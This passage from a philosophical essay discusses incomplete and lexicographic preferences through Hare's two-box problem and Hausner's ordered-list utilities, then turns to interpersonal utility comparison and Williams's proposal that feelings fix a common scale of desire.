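This policy makes Anna's choices depend on her past. A friend with the same values who had always been a clarinettist could accept the law career that Anna must refuse. It isn't clearly irrational for Anna to stand by an earlier decision when the alternative is a definite loss, though someone who thinks that only future outcomes matter will find the policy hard to justify. She acts as if she had settled on a weight for money below about 0.48, at which the clarinet career ranks above the law career even with the bonus. The risk of loss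 gives her a reason to make her choices consistent over time, but it doesn't show that she must have ranked the careers before she chose.

### Hare's two boxes

The philosopher Caspar Hare described a harder problem in 2010. In a version with Anna's careers, a fair coin decides which of two boxes contains the law contract and which contains the clarinet contract. The contract in the left box comes with the bonus. Anna must choose a box without looking inside.

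| Coin | Left box | Right box |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Law with bonus (3.2, 1) | Clarinet (1, 3) |
| Tails | Clarinet with bonus (1.2, 3) | Law (3, 1) |

The right box has an expected utility of 2, whatever the weight on money. The left box has an expected utility of 2 + 0.2w, which is higher by 0.06 when w is 0.3 and by 0.14 when w is 0.7, so it is higher on every function in the set. Yet if the coin lands heads, Anna can't rank the contents of the boxes, as shown earlier. If it lands tails, she can't rank them either, because the left box's contents have a utility of 2.46 against the right's 1.60 when w is 0.3, but 1.74 against 2.40 when w is 0.7.

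One response is that she should take the left box, because both boxes give her the same chance of each career and only the left one adds a bonus. A more careful version of the argument adds a third box, which contains the law contract on heads and the clarinet contract on tails, with no bonus. The left box is better than the third box however the coin lands. The third box differs from the right box only in which side of the coin brings which career. If Anna doesn't care about that difference, she should prefer the left box to the right one.

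The other response is that Anna may take either box. She knows that she would have no preference for the left box if she looked inside, so it is strange to insist on that preference while she is ignorant. Miriam Schoenfield defended a view of this kind in 2014, arguing that Anna needn't choose an option just because every function in the set favours it. On this view, Anna isn't indifferent between the third box and the right box, because they contain different careers however the coin lands and she can't rank those careers.

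The second response relies on the attractive idea that nobody should prefer an option if she knows she wouldn't prefer it with more information. This is sound when preferences are complete and meet the usual conditions. If Anna wouldn't prefer the left box after either result, she would like the right box at least as much after both, and so should like it at least as much now. But this reasoning fails when preferences have gaps, because Anna may neither prefer the left box nor like the right box at least as much. The first response therefore seems better, at least if Anna cares only about what she might get and how likely she is to get it.

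### Values that outrank others

Someone can also rank everything and still not have a single scale. Suppose a father puts his daughter's survival above any amount of money. His first choice is that she lives and he gains a million euros, his second is that she lives and he gains nothing, and his last is that she dies and he gains nothing.

We can't use the standard gamble to give the middle outcome a number. If we offer him the best outcome with any probability below 1 and the worst otherwise, he refuses, because the gamble puts his daughter at risk. If the probability is exactly 1, he accepts. He is never indifferent, so continuity fails. On a scale from 0 to 1, the middle outcome would need the largest number below 1, which doesn't exist.

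In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed how to represent preferences like these. If someone meets the other von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, we can give each outcome an ordered list of numbers instead of a single number. To compare two lists, we look at the first entries, and at the second only if the first are equal, much as we put words in alphabetical order. The father's outcomes could be (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0), with the first entry for survival and the second for money.

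We calculate the expected value of each entry separately. A 99.9 per cent chance of the best outcome, with the worst otherwise, has the expected value (0.999, 0.999). This is worse than (1, 0) because its first entry is less than 1. So the father does maximise an expected value, but that value is a list of numbers rather than a single number.

The lists don't give a rate of exchange between survival and money. If we added five times the first entry to the second, the outcomes would become (1, 6), (1, 5) and (0, 0), and all his preferences would stay the same. The second entry is informative only when two options give his daughter the same chance of survival.

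Few people could live by such a ranking. Almost everything the father does, such as driving to work instead of staying at home, slightly changes his daughter's chances. If the first entry decides every such case, money will hardly ever matter to him. Ignoring changes in risk smaller than one in a million would not solve the problem, because he might then accept a euro for an increase just below that limit a thousand times. He would have €1,000 and an extra risk to his daughter of nearly one in a thousand, which he would have refused as a single offer. People who say that a life is beyond price may have a very high exchange rate between money and life, or may simply refuse to consider certain trades.

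### Comparing one person with another

Even if Anna's values fit on one scale, someone else's might not fit on the same scale. *Affect, desire and interpretation* (Williams, 2023) begins with two friends who want to exercise together. One prefers running and the other walking, and it seems to matter who cares more. Suppose Anna's utilities are 3 for running and 2 for walking, while her friend Ben's are 1 and 9. Walking has the larger total, 11 to 4. But multiplying Anna's utilities by 20 changes none of her preferences, and it gives running the larger total, 61 to 49.

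The zero of each scale is arbitrary too, so their choices don't even show which of them wants to walk more. The problem also affects politics. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any rule for combining individual rankings into a social ranking violates at least one plausible condition. We can avoid his result if we can compare how strongly different people want things.

One possible convention gives everyone's worst outcome the number 0 and everyone's best the number 1, but Williams describes people for whom this goes wrong. Bob hates nearly everything and chooses what he hates least, while Bob* loves nearly everything and chooses what he loves most. They have the same beliefs, rank everything in the same order and make the same choices, so the convention gives them the same numbers, even though Bob* surely wants to go running more than Bob does.

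In earlier work, Williams proposed that a person's real beliefs and desires are those that make best sense of his choices, given his evidence. Making sense of his choices includes attributing reasonable desires to him. It would be unreasonable, for example, to prefer granary bread to white as strongly as one wants to avoid torture. A standard of reasonable desire could supply a common scale, but it would be the wrong one here, because Bob and Bob* have the same evidence and make the same choices, so the theory would give them the same desires.

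Williams therefore adds feelings to the evidence about what people want. He assumes that pleasant and unpleasant feelings differ in strength, and that we can compare their strength between people. He then proposes that rationality requires feelings to match desires. Believing that something is true should please a person to a certain degree only if she wants it for its own sake to the same degree, and likewise for displeasure and aversion. Bob* is pleased when he believes that he is out running, while Bob is displeased when he believes that he is. We make best sense of them by attributing a desire to run to Bob* and an aversion to running to Bob. The feelings supply a common zero and a common unit.

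A feeling can help determine how strongly someone wants a thing without being what she wants, so this isn't a return to hedonism. The mother who buys life insurance can be glad now that her children will be secure, and her gladness is evidence of how much she wants their security. Williams also denies that feelings justify desires. A man who enjoys other people's suffering has no reason to want more of it, and should change what he enjoys.

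People's feelings often don't match their desires. Williams discusses Sally, who devotes much of her life to fighting climate change but feels almost as bad when someone pushes in front of her in a queue as she does about climate change. He suggests that part of this mismatch comes from how agitated she feels, which is separate from how unpleasant the feeling is, and he counts the rest as irrational. This is plausible if someone has only a few such reactions, but if most of her feelings were out of proportion, it would be hard to say which of them set her scale.

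Temperament also raises a problem. Suppose a calm man makes the same choices as an excitable one but feels everything half as strongly. By Williams's principle he wants everything half as much, so his wishes should count half as much as the other man's when the two disagree. He may indeed want things less, or he may only be calmer. Williams can't easily allow for the second possibility, because he relies on feelings to determine how strong desires are where choices don't.

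Williams's proposal is about what makes comparisons between people true and doesn't address how to check them. An economist who wanted to weigh a tax's harm to the rich against its benefit to the poor would still need to find out how strongly each group feels, and Robbins denied that any observation could show this.
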